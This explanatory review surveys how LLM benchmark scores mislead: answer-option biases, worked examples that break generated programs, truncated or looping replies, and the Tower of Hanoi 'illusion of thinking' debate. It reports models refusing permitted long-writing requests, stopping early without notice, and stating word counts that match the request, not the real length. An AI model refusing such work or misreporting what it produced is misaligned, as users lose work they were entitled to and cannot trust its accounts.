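Constrained generation also failed for some models on one type of question, where the answer was a set of numbered statements. Lasik and colleagues tried to allow only the tokens that make up the numbers 1 to 20. Some models split numbers into several tokens and, under this constraint, joined the pieces into long numbers that matched no statement, so the researchers couldn't use the constraint for those models.

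A preference for one answer can raise a score as well as lower it. In another test, Lasik and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the answers is correct", so that option was always right. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, rose from 30–42% to 58–61% on the Polish exams but fell to 20% and 16% on the English ones. Every other model did worse on these questions than on the originals. Lasik and colleagues attribute the Polish gain to a preference for the "none" option, and the gain is not evidence of medical knowledge.

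### Examples that made programs worse

In the Polish exams, the sample carried no information about the right answer, so using it could only lower a model's score. Worked examples of the actual task should help, and often do. *FindStatBench* (Dan, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of mathematical rules about objects such as permutations and graphs. The model reads a description of a rule and up to five worked examples, then writes a Python function that applies the rule. The benchmark runs each function on many hidden inputs.

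Some of the rules are *statistics*, which turn an object into a whole number, and others are *maps*, which turn it into another object. Dan took 199 tasks and gave them to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, with zero, one, three or five examples:

| Examples | Statistics: inputs correct | Maps: inputs correct | Tasks fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% | 70.8% | 35.2% |
| 1 | 58.6% | 50.7% | 40.2% |
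| 3 | 58.7% | 44.7% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 43.5% | 38.7% |

A single example produced all of the gain on statistics and most of the drop on maps. The gain would make sense if the example mainly clarified the format or a convention that the description left vague.

Dan traces the entire fall in accuracy on maps to three well-known maps. The model's programs for these were right on every hidden input when it saw no examples, but on only 0.06%, 1.1% and 12.7% of them when it saw five. One of the three, a map on permutations, has 61,219 hidden inputs and accounts for about three quarters of the correct answers lost on the three. The accuracy figures for maps give every input equal weight, so a few tasks with many inputs can dominate them. The number of tasks fully solved rose slightly with examples, from 70 to 77 out of 199. The experiment is good evidence that examples can lead the model to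 write a wrong program where it would otherwise write a correct one, but weak evidence that they usually make it worse at maps.

Overfitting doesn't explain why the programs written after seeing the examples failed. An overfitted program, like Codex's polygon function, works on the examples it has seen and fails on everything else. Dan ran the programs on the five examples from the prompt. For all three maps, the program written without seeing the examples got all five right, and the program written after seeing them got none right.

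Dan's explanation is that the model can program these standard maps from memory once it reads the description, but five long examples lead it to abandon the standard algorithm and work out the rule from the examples instead. The code Dan prints for one map only partly supports this. The map takes a way of writing a number as a sum, such as 4+2+1, draws each part as a row of dots, and counts the dots in each column, which gives 3+2+1+1. The standard program gets each column's count by counting the parts long enough to reach it.

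The program written after five examples does the same counting, but before it starts, an extra step deletes zeros from the end of its list. The list is all zeros at that point, so the step deletes all of it and leaves the program nowhere to store its first count. The program was right on one hidden input out of 1,739, presumably the empty sum, which it handles separately. Dan also blames a command that stops the counting early, but that command is harmless because the parts come in decreasing order. On this map, the model seems to have kept the right method and added a serious bug. The other two maps may be better cases of a changed method. With only one program per task for each number of examples, it is hard to tell how many of the errors would recur if the model tried again.

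Running the program on the examples in its prompt would have exposed all three failures. Dan tried a version of this on the full benchmark of 2,329 tasks. When a program failed any of its examples, Dan gave the model the failed cases, with the expected and actual outputs, and allowed one more attempt. The share of tasks that Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct fully solved rose from 37.8% to 42.7%. The second attempt improved the results on 385 tasks and worsened them on 274.

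## Why do some answers stop partway?

A model that has to colour a ring of 500 vertices might return colours for only the first 120. The test software may have cut the list off, or the model may have used most of its token limit on reasoning. The model may also have left out the rest to save space, or lost track of its position in the ring.

An answer that stops partway usually scores zero whatever the cause, but the cause can often be found in the stored reply. A model normally ends its reply by producing a special end token. Most software for running language models has a *stop reason* field that records whether the model produced this token or reached its token limit.

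| Cause | How the reply ended | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The test software cut the answer | At the token limit | An answer that breaks off mid-sentence |
| Reasoning used up the tokens | At the token limit | A reasoning block that never closes, with no answer after it |
| The model abbreviated | The model ended it | "And so on", an apology, an offer to continue, or too few items |
| The model lost track | Usually the model ended it | Skipped steps, or steps that use the wrong values |

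These signs can overlap. A skipped step, for example, could be an abbreviation or a mistake.

### Answers cut off by the test software

*System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) studies whether software can tell which chat system wrote an answer. One part of the data came from 250 questions about brands in five industries. Three systems answered each question five times, with a cap of 1,024 tokens per answer. Under this cap, 83.1% of the answers from Google's Gemini 3 Flash stopped mid-sentence, compared with 2.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 0.5% for Perplexity's sonar-pro.

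The 2.2% excludes another 136 GPT-5.2 answers, about 11% of its total, which came back empty and without an error message. They were concentrated on questions that tend to need long answers, and Żatuchin attributes them to the same cap. Hidden reasoning usually counts towards the cap, which might explain why these answers were empty and not just short, but this is a guess. An earlier, unpublished version of the analysis had counted the 136 as answers that named no brand, which made the effect of a setting in the test software look like a finding about GPT-5.2.

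Żatuchin judged whether an answer was complete by its last character, such as a full stop or a closing bracket. A stricter test also counted answers ending in a colon or closing formatting marks as incomplete. This raised Gemini's share of incomplete answers only slightly on the industry questions, to 88.2%, but from 9.2% to 39.4% on Christmas gift questions. The last character is therefore a poor substitute for a stop reason when answers often end in lists or headings.

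The stop reason is recorded when the model stops generating, so it can't show whether the answer was damaged afterward. On a set of questions about company reputations, 70.8% of Gemini's answers looked unfinished, with a median length of 104 characters. Żatuchin traces this to a fault in how the answers were stored, so the model may well have finished them.

### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

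Reasoning models usually put their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, and write the answer after the closing one. If the reasoning uses up the whole token limit before the closing marker, the answer is zero tokens long and there is nothing to score. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) calls this *reasoning-trace overflow*. Long reasoning that still leads to an answer doesn't count as overflow.

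One study measured how often seven open-weight models (models that anyone can download) overflowed a generous limit of 32,000 tokens on six sets of coding problems. The models had 7 to 32 billion parameters. On simple functions, most models rarely overflowed, though NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B did on 27.7% of them. On harder problems, including some from programming contests, several models overflowed more than half the time. Within Alibaba's Qwen3 family, larger models overflowed much less often.

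The length of the required answer explains only part of this. In one task, the model sees a short function and one of its outputs, and has to find an input that produces that output. The answer is short, but three of the seven models often overflowed. Most models had little trouble with the reverse task of working out the output from the input. The two tasks may differ because following a function forwards has a natural end, whereas a search for a suitable input can go on indefinitely.

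Most of the overflowing replies repeated the same text in a loop. Twist and colleagues looked for a stretch of at least 2,000 characters in which the same text repeated three or more times, and found one in 94% of overflows. Among replies that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer, 99% had no such loop. A higher token limit would therefore help few of the overflowing replies reach an answer, because a loop can use up any limit. The models always output the most likely next token, which tends to encourage repetition, so loops may be less common under other settings.

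Twist and colleagues first tried to prevent overflow by adding an instruction to the prompt. One told the model to skip step-by-step reasoning and briefly consider key points such as inputs, outputs and edge cases. This cut Qwen3-8B's average overflow rate from 21.4% to 3.6% with similar accuracy. But the same instruction, and another that asked for concise reasoning, lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, which rarely overflowed without them, by 17 to 19 percentage points. Every instruction they tried made OpenReason-7B overflow more. Asking for at most 8,000 tokens of reasoning did little for most models.

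A more direct method is to have software end the reasoning. Once the model has used a set number of reasoning tokens, the software inserts the closing marker, and the model has to start its answer. With a well-chosen cut-off, the average accuracy of CodeReason-7B, an NVIDIA model trained for coding, rose by almost 20 points, so the model could already write at least some of the programs it had failed to produce. Twist and colleagues picked the best cut-off for each model after seeing the results, so someone choosing it in advance would probably gain less.

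No single cut-off suits every model. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning, while Qwen3-32B scored 25 and 30 points higher with reasoning on the two sets of contest problems. All seven models are fairly small, so these rates may not apply to frontier models.

### Answers that the model cuts short

A model can also stop with plenty of tokens left, as some have done when asked for long Tower of Hanoi solutions. Researchers can deliberately train a model to stop early. In both cases the model ends the reply itself, so the stop reason looks normal.

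*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that specify a length. The benchmark has 360 tasks in English and Chinese, including answering questions, summarising documents and writing stories. Each task is repeated with different length requirements, which ask for exactly, at most or at least a certain length, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese). This gives 10,800 prompts, which 26 models answered.

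The *length deviation*, D, is the actual length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. When the prompt asks for an exact length, the score out of 100 is 100e^(5D) for a reply that is too short and 100e^(−2D) for one that is too long. A reply 50% under the target scores 8, and one 50% over scores 37, because a user can delete extra text more easily than add what is missing.

Most models handled short length targets reasonably well but long ones badly. When the prompt asked for exactly 8,192 words, 15 of the 26 models averaged no more than 4,096 words, and seven of those averaged no more than 2,048. Output token limits explain only part of this. In a further test with targets of up to 32,768 words, the Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen models reached their output limits, but the other models that missed the target stopped well before reaching their limits.

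Zhang and colleagues describe two "lazy" strategies, which they detect by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "exceeds the capacity":

- *Direct refusal* is a reply of under 100 words that contains one of these phrases. One from OpenAI's o3-mini reads, "I'm sorry, but I won't be able to produce an output that long."
- *Refusal with attempt* is a longer reply that contains one of the phrases. The model might apologise, then give an outline or the opening of the story.

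When prompts asked for an exact length, outright refusals and refusals with attempts were both negligible up to 1,024 words. A few refusals with attempts appeared at 2,048 words, and at 4,096 the combined rate was still under 5% for most models. At 8,192 it averaged more than 10%. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini each reached nearly 50%; o1-mini mostly made an attempt, while o3-mini mostly refused outright. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B also refused much more often at this length, and Meta's Llama models refused least.

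Searching for phrases is a rough method. It would count a long story in which a character says "I'm sorry" as a refusal with an attempt, though the negligible rates at shorter lengths suggest that this was uncommon. The opposite error is probably more important. If a model writes 2,000 of 8,192 words and ends without comment, the search doesn't count it as lazy, and nothing in the reply shows whether the model was saving effort or couldn't continue.

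Changing the wording of the request helps to show whether o3-mini stops early because it can't write more or because it refuses to. When asked for exactly 4,096 words, it averaged 4% over the target in English and 8% under in Chinese. At exactly 8,192 words, its English replies averaged 80% under. But when the prompt asked for *at least* 8,192 words, its average shortfall across both languages was only 12%. The model could evidently write at that length, and something about the request for an exact length led it to refuse. GPT-4o fell more than 80% short under both wordings, so its short replies may well reflect a real limit.

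Zhang and colleagues suspect that safety training taught OpenAI's models to decline very long requests. Safety training can't be the whole explanation, because they also found refusals in a base model, which has not yet been trained to follow instructions.

A model's own word count is little help in detecting an incomplete answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to state how many words they had written, the stated numbers were usually closer to the requested length than to the real one. GLM-4-9B-Chat repeated the requested number. An incomplete reply can therefore end with a statement that it is the right length.

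Ma and Liu (2025) looked for the same behaviour on a much smaller scale in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*. Their three prompts asked for an explanation of five topics in quantum mechanics, a list of at least eight challenges in AI alignment, and a 1,000-word essay. GPT-4o missed two of the topics, listed only five challenges, and wrote 326 words of the essay.

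They then added an instruction to be as detailed and exhaustive as possible, and made the model's choice of words slightly more random. GPT-4o's essay grew from 326 words to 988, so the original length probably wasn't due to a token cap or an inability to write at length. But the total length of the alignment answer fell slightly, from 299 words to 269.

Ma and Liu conclude that laziness is widespread, and suggest that models learned to be brief from human ratings. Their evidence is too limited to support either claim. They report five combinations of prompt and model, using only GPT-4o and DeepSeek, and didn't test the effect of human ratings. The results do show that asking for a specific number of items ("list eight") makes an incomplete answer easy to spot, even when the answer includes no notice that it stopped early.

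### Losing track of the procedure

A model can also fail because it loses its place in a long series of steps. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with simple arithmetic. The prompt gives two numbers, S1 and S2, then a list of steps such as S3 = S1 + S2 and S4 = S3 − S2. Since the prompt supplies the method, the model only has to carry out every step and return the last value between two answer tags.

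In a test of 15 open-weight models on procedures of 5 to 95 steps, average accuracy fell from 63% at 5 steps to 20% at 95. The share of replies with a readable answer also fell, by about 25 percentage points. Replies with no readable answer rose from 28.8% of incorrect replies at 5 steps to 43.1% at 95, so missing answers, as well as wrong numbers, contributed to the decline in accuracy.

A tight token limit is unlikely to be why answers stop partway, because when a model reached 32,768 tokens without an answer, Panda and colleagues reran it with the longest context it supports. Some of the missing answers could still be loops like those Twist and colleagues found.

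They also counted the steps labelled in each reply and compared the count with the length of the procedure. This table shows how four models changed between 5 and 95 steps:

| Model | Fall in readable answers (points) | Rise in replies with too few steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.8 | 45.8 |
| Sarvam-30B | 51.0 | 35.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.4 | 53.8 |

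Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave an answer almost as often on long procedures as on short ones, but far more of its replies to the long ones were missing steps. In a score table, a wrong answer with missing steps looks like an ordinary arithmetic error.

A missing step isn't always a failure. GPT-OSS-120B gave intermediate values in only 15.5% of its replies, yet it had the highest overall accuracy of the 15 models, at 60%. The omissions were partly due to the prompt, which asked the model to show every step but also to output only the tagged answer, so a model that left out its working was still following one of the two contradictory instructions. Step labels don't prove that a model worked through the steps, either, since some replies copied out the procedure, labels included, without computing anything.

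Panda and colleagues also checked the values in the ten models that usually showed their steps. They marked a step as correct if it followed from the model's own earlier values, so one slip didn't make every later step wrong. The models got through an average of 88.8% of the steps before their first error on 5-step procedures, but only 28.4% on 95-step procedures.

Arithmetic slips were the most common first error, but the share of first errors that involved skipping a step or using the wrong values rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as procedures got longer. Stopping early was the first error in under 4% of replies for nearly every model. This figure understates how often models stopped early because it excludes replies that contained another error before the model stopped.

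Another comparison helps show whether models skip steps because they lose track of earlier values or because they abbreviate. Panda and colleagues varied how far back a step could reach for its values, from one step to seven, while keeping the same range of procedure lengths. Skipped steps stayed at about 7 to 9% of first errors, though they should have become more common with longer reaches if losing track were the cause. Wrong values rose from 14.8% of first errors to between 22% and 26%. This suggests that models use wrong values because they lose track, while skipped steps may have more to do with the length of the task.

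### Running out of tokens or answering "unprovable"

A model can cut short its work even when the answer is a single digit and can't be shortened. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on programs in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of facts and rules. The model had to answer 1 if a statement followed from the program and 0 if it didn't. Half the statements were provable. Problem depth, the length of the longest chain of rules in the proof, ranged from 0 to 22.

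The two Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before they answered, despite a limit of about 82,000. This happened even at depth 10, where the typical problem was only about 2,500 tokens long. Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 usually did answer, but beyond depth 10 they increasingly answered "unprovable" whether or not that was correct. GPT-5.5 did this less and was the most accurate model, though its accuracy fell to 67% at depth 20.

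Accuracy may exaggerate the difference between these failures. A model that always answers "unprovable" and one that always runs out of tokens both fail to solve the problem, but the first scores 50% and the second scores 0% if missing answers count as wrong.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that the models that default to "unprovable" are in effect giving up. The length of the replies supports this. At depth 22, a typical program has about 2,400 rules and 6,400 facts, and a full proof needs all of them. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged under 20,000 output tokens, little more than two per rule or fact, so they can't have written out the whole proof. They also had more than 40,000 tokens left.

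But losing track would produce the same bias. A proof fails if any part of it is missing, so a model that overlooks one fact among thousands will conclude that the statement is unprovable. In its reasoning at depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made this kind of error on 97 of the 100 provable statements, treating some condition as unsupported when the program did support it.

The model's reasoning was not much better when its answers were correct. It correctly answered "unprovable" for 91 statements, but identified the missing fact in its reasoning for only 11% of them.

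## Does a missing answer show that the model cannot solve the problem?

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models failed the puzzle almost completely once the stack reached eight or nine disks. They concluded that the models' reasoning breaks down beyond a certain complexity. Critics replied that the models could work out the solution but didn't write it all out. Either explanation would lead to a score of zero, so the score alone can't show which is correct.

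### The collapse in accuracy

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust:

- *Tower of Hanoi* with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- *Checker Jumping* swaps n red and n blue checkers on a line with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- *River Crossing* takes n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
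- *Blocks World* rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to give the complete list of moves. In the Hanoi puzzle, for example, [1, 0, 2] means "move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". A simulator then carried out the moves. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but a list with more moves than necessary could still be correct. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without extended reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per reply, and each model gave 25 replies at each puzzle size.

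Accuracy fell to near zero on all four puzzles as they grew. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, but its accuracy collapsed at nine. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew until about the point where accuracy collapsed, then wrote less even though they had plenty of tokens left. This drop in reasoning length was sharpest in o3-mini.

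Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm in the prompt, and accuracy barely changed. They see this as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. The evidence is stronger for Tower of Hanoi than for Checker Jumping. The Hanoi algorithm produces the moves directly, but the Checker Jumping algorithm is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it takes far more work than writing the final list. The prompt also told models only that they "can" use the algorithm, as Shin (2025) notes in a journal-club review, so a model that ignored it was still following instructions.

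### Lawsen's comment

The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. It argues that the models understood the puzzle and cut their answers short. Its main evidence is a partial answer that someone else got when repeating the Hanoi test, in which the model explained why it stopped: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." The paper doesn't report how often this happened.

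Lawsen also noticed that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat for three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, yet the original Apple paper included such cases and scored every reply to them as a failure. Lawsen then asked several models for a Lua function that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Accuracy was "very high", though Lawsen gives no figure and says there were too few trials for good statistics.

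The comment spread widely, and many readers took it for a serious rebuttal. Shin at first attributed it to Anthropic researchers but later published a correction. The news site The Decoder reports that Lawsen described it as a joke full of errors. In *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Kellogg (2025) quotes a post in which Lawsen says it was meant as "obvious satire". In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismisses it as an error-ridden joke.

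Although the critique began as a joke, its River Crossing objection is correct, and the revised Apple paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues say they made the change because larger puzzles need a bigger boat, which alters the structure of the problem. They don't plainly say that the puzzles they removed had no solution. They also point out that most models were already failing at three pairs, where a solution exists and takes 11 moves.

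Lawsen goes too far in saying that models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems". The comment doesn't show a model doing this.

### Would the answers have fitted?

A Hanoi move in the required format takes about 10 tokens, so the length of a full answer is easy to estimate:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
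| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

A hard token limit explains failures at 13 disks or more, and Shojaee and colleagues have removed those sizes from the revised paper. But it can't explain a collapse at eight or nine disks. Even a model that used 20,000 tokens on reasoning would have had ample room for the 255 moves that eight disks require.

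The first version of Lawsen's comment reached a different answer because it assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again after every move. The number of tokens would then grow with the square of the number of moves and use up the 64,000 available at seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers pointed out that the models don't do this, and the corrected version drops the assumption. It accepts that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues that models stop before they have to, perhaps because they misjudge how much they can write.

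Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) make a similar mistake in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*. They estimate 8 tokens per move and calculate that the token limit makes failure inevitable at around 13 disks. They say this matches the Apple results, but their figure is about five disks too high.

The best evidence that the models did not stop voluntarily is where their errors occurred. In the Apple tests, the first wrong move typically came around move 100 of 1,023 in a ten-disk puzzle, and around move 40 or 50 of 255 in an eight-disk puzzle. If those moves were illegal, the models made mistakes long before length became a problem.

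*BeyondBench* (2025) prints a reply of this kind from Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, to a seven-disk puzzle. The first 22 moves are correct. Move 23 puts disk 5 on top of disk 3, and more invalid moves follow until move 63, where the reply states that all the disks have arrived. The shortest solution for seven disks takes 127 moves, while the shortest for six takes 63. The model didn't decline to answer or say that it was abbreviating.

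The Apple data can't rule out voluntary stopping altogether, though. Shojaee and colleagues don't say how their simulator recorded a list of legal moves that ended too soon. They analysed only replies in the requested format, but don't say how many they discarded or whether a shortened list counted as following the format. They presumably discarded replies that gave a program instead of the list. The published scores therefore don't show how often models abbreviated, declined or wrote code.

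### Does writing a program prove the ability?

The Lua test changes what the model is asked to produce, so a function was the right reply. But a model that writes a correct program may not be able to work out the program's result, as GPT-4.1's scores on DSR-Bench showed.

Using 15 disks also makes the test look harder than it is. The standard program moves all but the largest disk out of the way, moves the largest disk, then moves the others on top of it. The same few lines work for 3 disks or 15, and they appear in many programming textbooks, so a model could reproduce them from memory.

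Lawrence Chan, of the AI evaluation group METR, gives a better argument for counting the program. According to The Decoder, Chan thinks a model that explains the method and offers working code has a functional understanding of the puzzle, and that avoiding thousands of error-prone steps shows good judgement. Chan also asks why anyone should judge a language model without the code interpreter that products like ChatGPT provide.

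Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning. They compare a model using tools to a student who asks to use software in an integration exam because it gives the answer instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can work it out.

Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different abilities. Someone who needs a solved puzzle and has an interpreter should accept the program, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can reliably follow a long procedure. Apple's own test supports this distinction. The models that received the Hanoi algorithm in the prompt still failed, so not knowing the algorithm can't have been their main problem, and the Lua test supports the same conclusion.

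### Asking for fewer moves at a time

If models fail because they tend not to write long lists, asking for short ones should help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt asked for a fixed number of moves, and the next prompt started from the resulting position, until the model solved the puzzle or made a mistake. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, the model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

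This is good evidence that reply length wasn't the whole problem. It doesn't show that the model couldn't work out individual moves, because the model still had to get a long run of them right. Results were worse when two copies of the model took turns with a shared memory of earlier moves, with trouble starting at four disks. The pair mostly made legal moves but kept going back and forth without reaching the goal.

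In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 solve the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, using a tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks or write a long answer, yet their performance collapsed at fewer disks than when they wrote the whole list of moves at once. They got stuck in loops. With eight disks, a model that returned to an earlier position repeated its previous move there about 40% of the time.

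These results come from single runs of two models, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain. But a tendency not to write out the answer doesn't easily explain the failures, which may have more to do with planning. A model that lists the moves from the start can reproduce a familiar sequence, but once it reaches an unusual position, it has to work out the next move.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that asking for one move at a time generally worked better than asking for the whole solution. They tested OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2, both at low reasoning effort, and reasoning models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They gave the models the best strategy in the prompt and showed them only the current position, with no history. Su and colleagues found the opposite, and either the supplied strategy or the missing history could explain the difference.

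Another of their set-ups directly tests whether models fail because they tend to avoid long answers. The model could write any number of moves before stopping, and the software would then ask it to continue from there. Stopping early carried no penalty, so a model whose only problem was avoiding long answers should have done well. GPT-5.2 did better on larger puzzles this way than with single moves, but the other models generally did not.

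On Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any one move. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour it was wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Asking several times and taking the most common answer doesn't fix these errors, because the model usually gives the same wrong answer. A bias against writing long lists can't explain them either, because the model was asked for only a single move.

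A model that fails to give the right move when asked one way may still find it when asked another way. Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini plan eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagreed, starting from both the current position and the one before, and then counted votes for the next move. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles this way. It solved none when asked for one move at a time, even with voting.

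### Small errors in long lists

A model can be good at every step and still rarely finish a long list correctly. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will complete the 255 moves for eight disks without a mistake only about 8% of the time. On the same assumption, DeepSeek-R1's 18.2% success rate at eight disks would require 99.3% accuracy per move. That accuracy would give a success rate of about 43% at seven disks and 3% at nine. The drop looks like a sudden collapse on a chart because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

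Khan and colleagues suggest that the Apple results might reflect this kind of build-up. Shojaee and colleagues tested a related idea by setting DeepSeek-R1's *temperature* to zero, which makes it always choose its most likely next token. The model collapsed slightly earlier, at eight disks, so random choices between tokens weren't the main cause. But the most likely token can also be wrong, and the test doesn't rule out small errors within the model.

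Raju and Netrapalli (2026) looked for such errors directly in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 for the first c moves of a ten-disk puzzle. They labelled the disks in random order so that a memorised solution wouldn't work, and gave the models a simple rule for finding which disk to move from the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form. The models had little to work out, but accuracy still collapsed as c grew.

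Their explanation starts with attention, the part of the model that decides which earlier tokens matter for the next one. They propose that slight errors in attention add up over a long text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers. One is a noise rate, r, and the other, q, is roughly the number of different ways in which the model might plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy for c moves is

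1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

For whole puzzles, a value of r that gives 98% accuracy at seven disks would give about 63% at eight, 22% at nine and 6% at ten. Accuracy stays high for short lists and then drops quickly, with no change in how the model works.

The formula fits their Hanoi results well and also fits most of their other tasks, such as reversing lists. They report that a fixed, independent chance of error per token fits badly, so the 99.3% estimate above is only a rough guide. A good fit doesn't prove the explanation, especially since a different assumption about how fast errors build up fits about equally well. Still, the experiment shows that a collapse can occur even when a model has the correct procedure. That counts as a failure of reasoning only if reasoning includes carrying out a known procedure accurately.

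In Apple's tests, models sometimes made their first error before move 50 with 12 disks, but got past move 100 with 10. Errors building up with length can't alone explain this, because the total number of disks then shouldn't matter so early. The drop in reasoning near the collapse might explain the difference, if models checked their work less on the larger puzzles.

### River Crossing and tools

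Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also repeated River Crossing with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It had little trouble with two-person boats, the setting in which most of Apple's models failed at three pairs. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were the hardest, probably because so few sequences of crossings work. So puzzles with long solutions aren't always hard, and Apple's results on River Crossing don't apply to every reasoning model of the time.

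Khan and colleagues tested o4-mini on River Crossing without tools. It solved only the most trivial puzzles and sometimes answered that solvable ones were "logically impossible". Such a reply has no list of moves, but it is a wrong answer about whether a solution exists. Since a model might give the same answer for a solvable puzzle, it shouldn't automatically get credit for calling an impossible one impossible.

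With a Python interpreter, o4-mini and GPT-4o both solved puzzles of up to five pairs, usually by having a program search through the possible crossings. At 20 pairs with a boat for four, that search was too large. GPT-4o ran a program based on a faulty strategy and returned an invalid solution. Although o4-mini also started with a faulty strategy, it simulated the crossings, found the error and switched to a strategy that worked.

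Khan and colleagues conclude that the models Apple tested lacked tools, not reasoning. Their examples show that o4-mini can solve the puzzle with an interpreter, but not that it could have solved it in text. Its failures at five pairs without tools suggest that it couldn't.

### Newer models

Results from newer models are more mixed than a universal collapse at eight disks would suggest. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Tower of Hanoi at increasing levels of difficulty. All the models solved the first two levels reliably, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. At the fourth, every model except Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 collapsed.

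*How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reports about 95% accuracy for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, at high reasoning effort. The task was an adaptation of Tower of Hanoi, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Apple's. The paper's more useful finding is that correcting a mistaken check in a model's reasoning, or corrupting a correct one, changed the accuracy of the final answer. This makes it more plausible that shorter reasoning on large puzzles is partly a cause of failure, and not just a sign that the models have given up.

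The newest models tested in these puzzle studies are GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, but OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6 and Gemini 4. The collapse at eight or nine disks was found in models from 2025, so it does not reliably show where current models fail.

### Telling inability from unwillingness

"Unwillingness" can only mean that a model leaves out something it does produce when asked differently. The most direct test is to ask the model for one move from each of several positions throughout a puzzle. If it gets 99.9% of these right, and its errors are independent, it should complete the 255-move list for eight disks about 77% of the time. If it almost never does, failed lists that contain only legal moves but end early point to unwillingness, while illegal moves suggest that the model loses accuracy over a long answer. A low score on the single moves would suggest inability, at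 least with that prompt.

Changing the request can help too, as it did with o3-mini's refusals to write exactly 8,192 words. But if a model that stopped after 60 correct moves makes errors as soon as it continues, the early stop may have hidden a real limit on the model's ability.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested 12 recent models by asking for one part of an engineering task separately. A prompt described a steel beam and a load, and the model had to calculate several quantities and label its reply "solved" or "cannot solve". Some loads were heavy enough to collapse the beam, so one quantity had no valid value. Two independent solvers had confirmed which loads were impossible, a check that would have caught the River Crossing error.

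Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 possible beams and calculated the limit correctly in all ten separate questions, but it rejected only 1 of the 20 impossible beams. On a new set of beams and spinning disks, it again accepted some impossible designs when asked for full answers. When asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected every impossible design and no possible ones. A test that asked only for full answers would have suggested that Opus 5 couldn't recognise an impossible design. Not all current models fail this way. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in the original sets.

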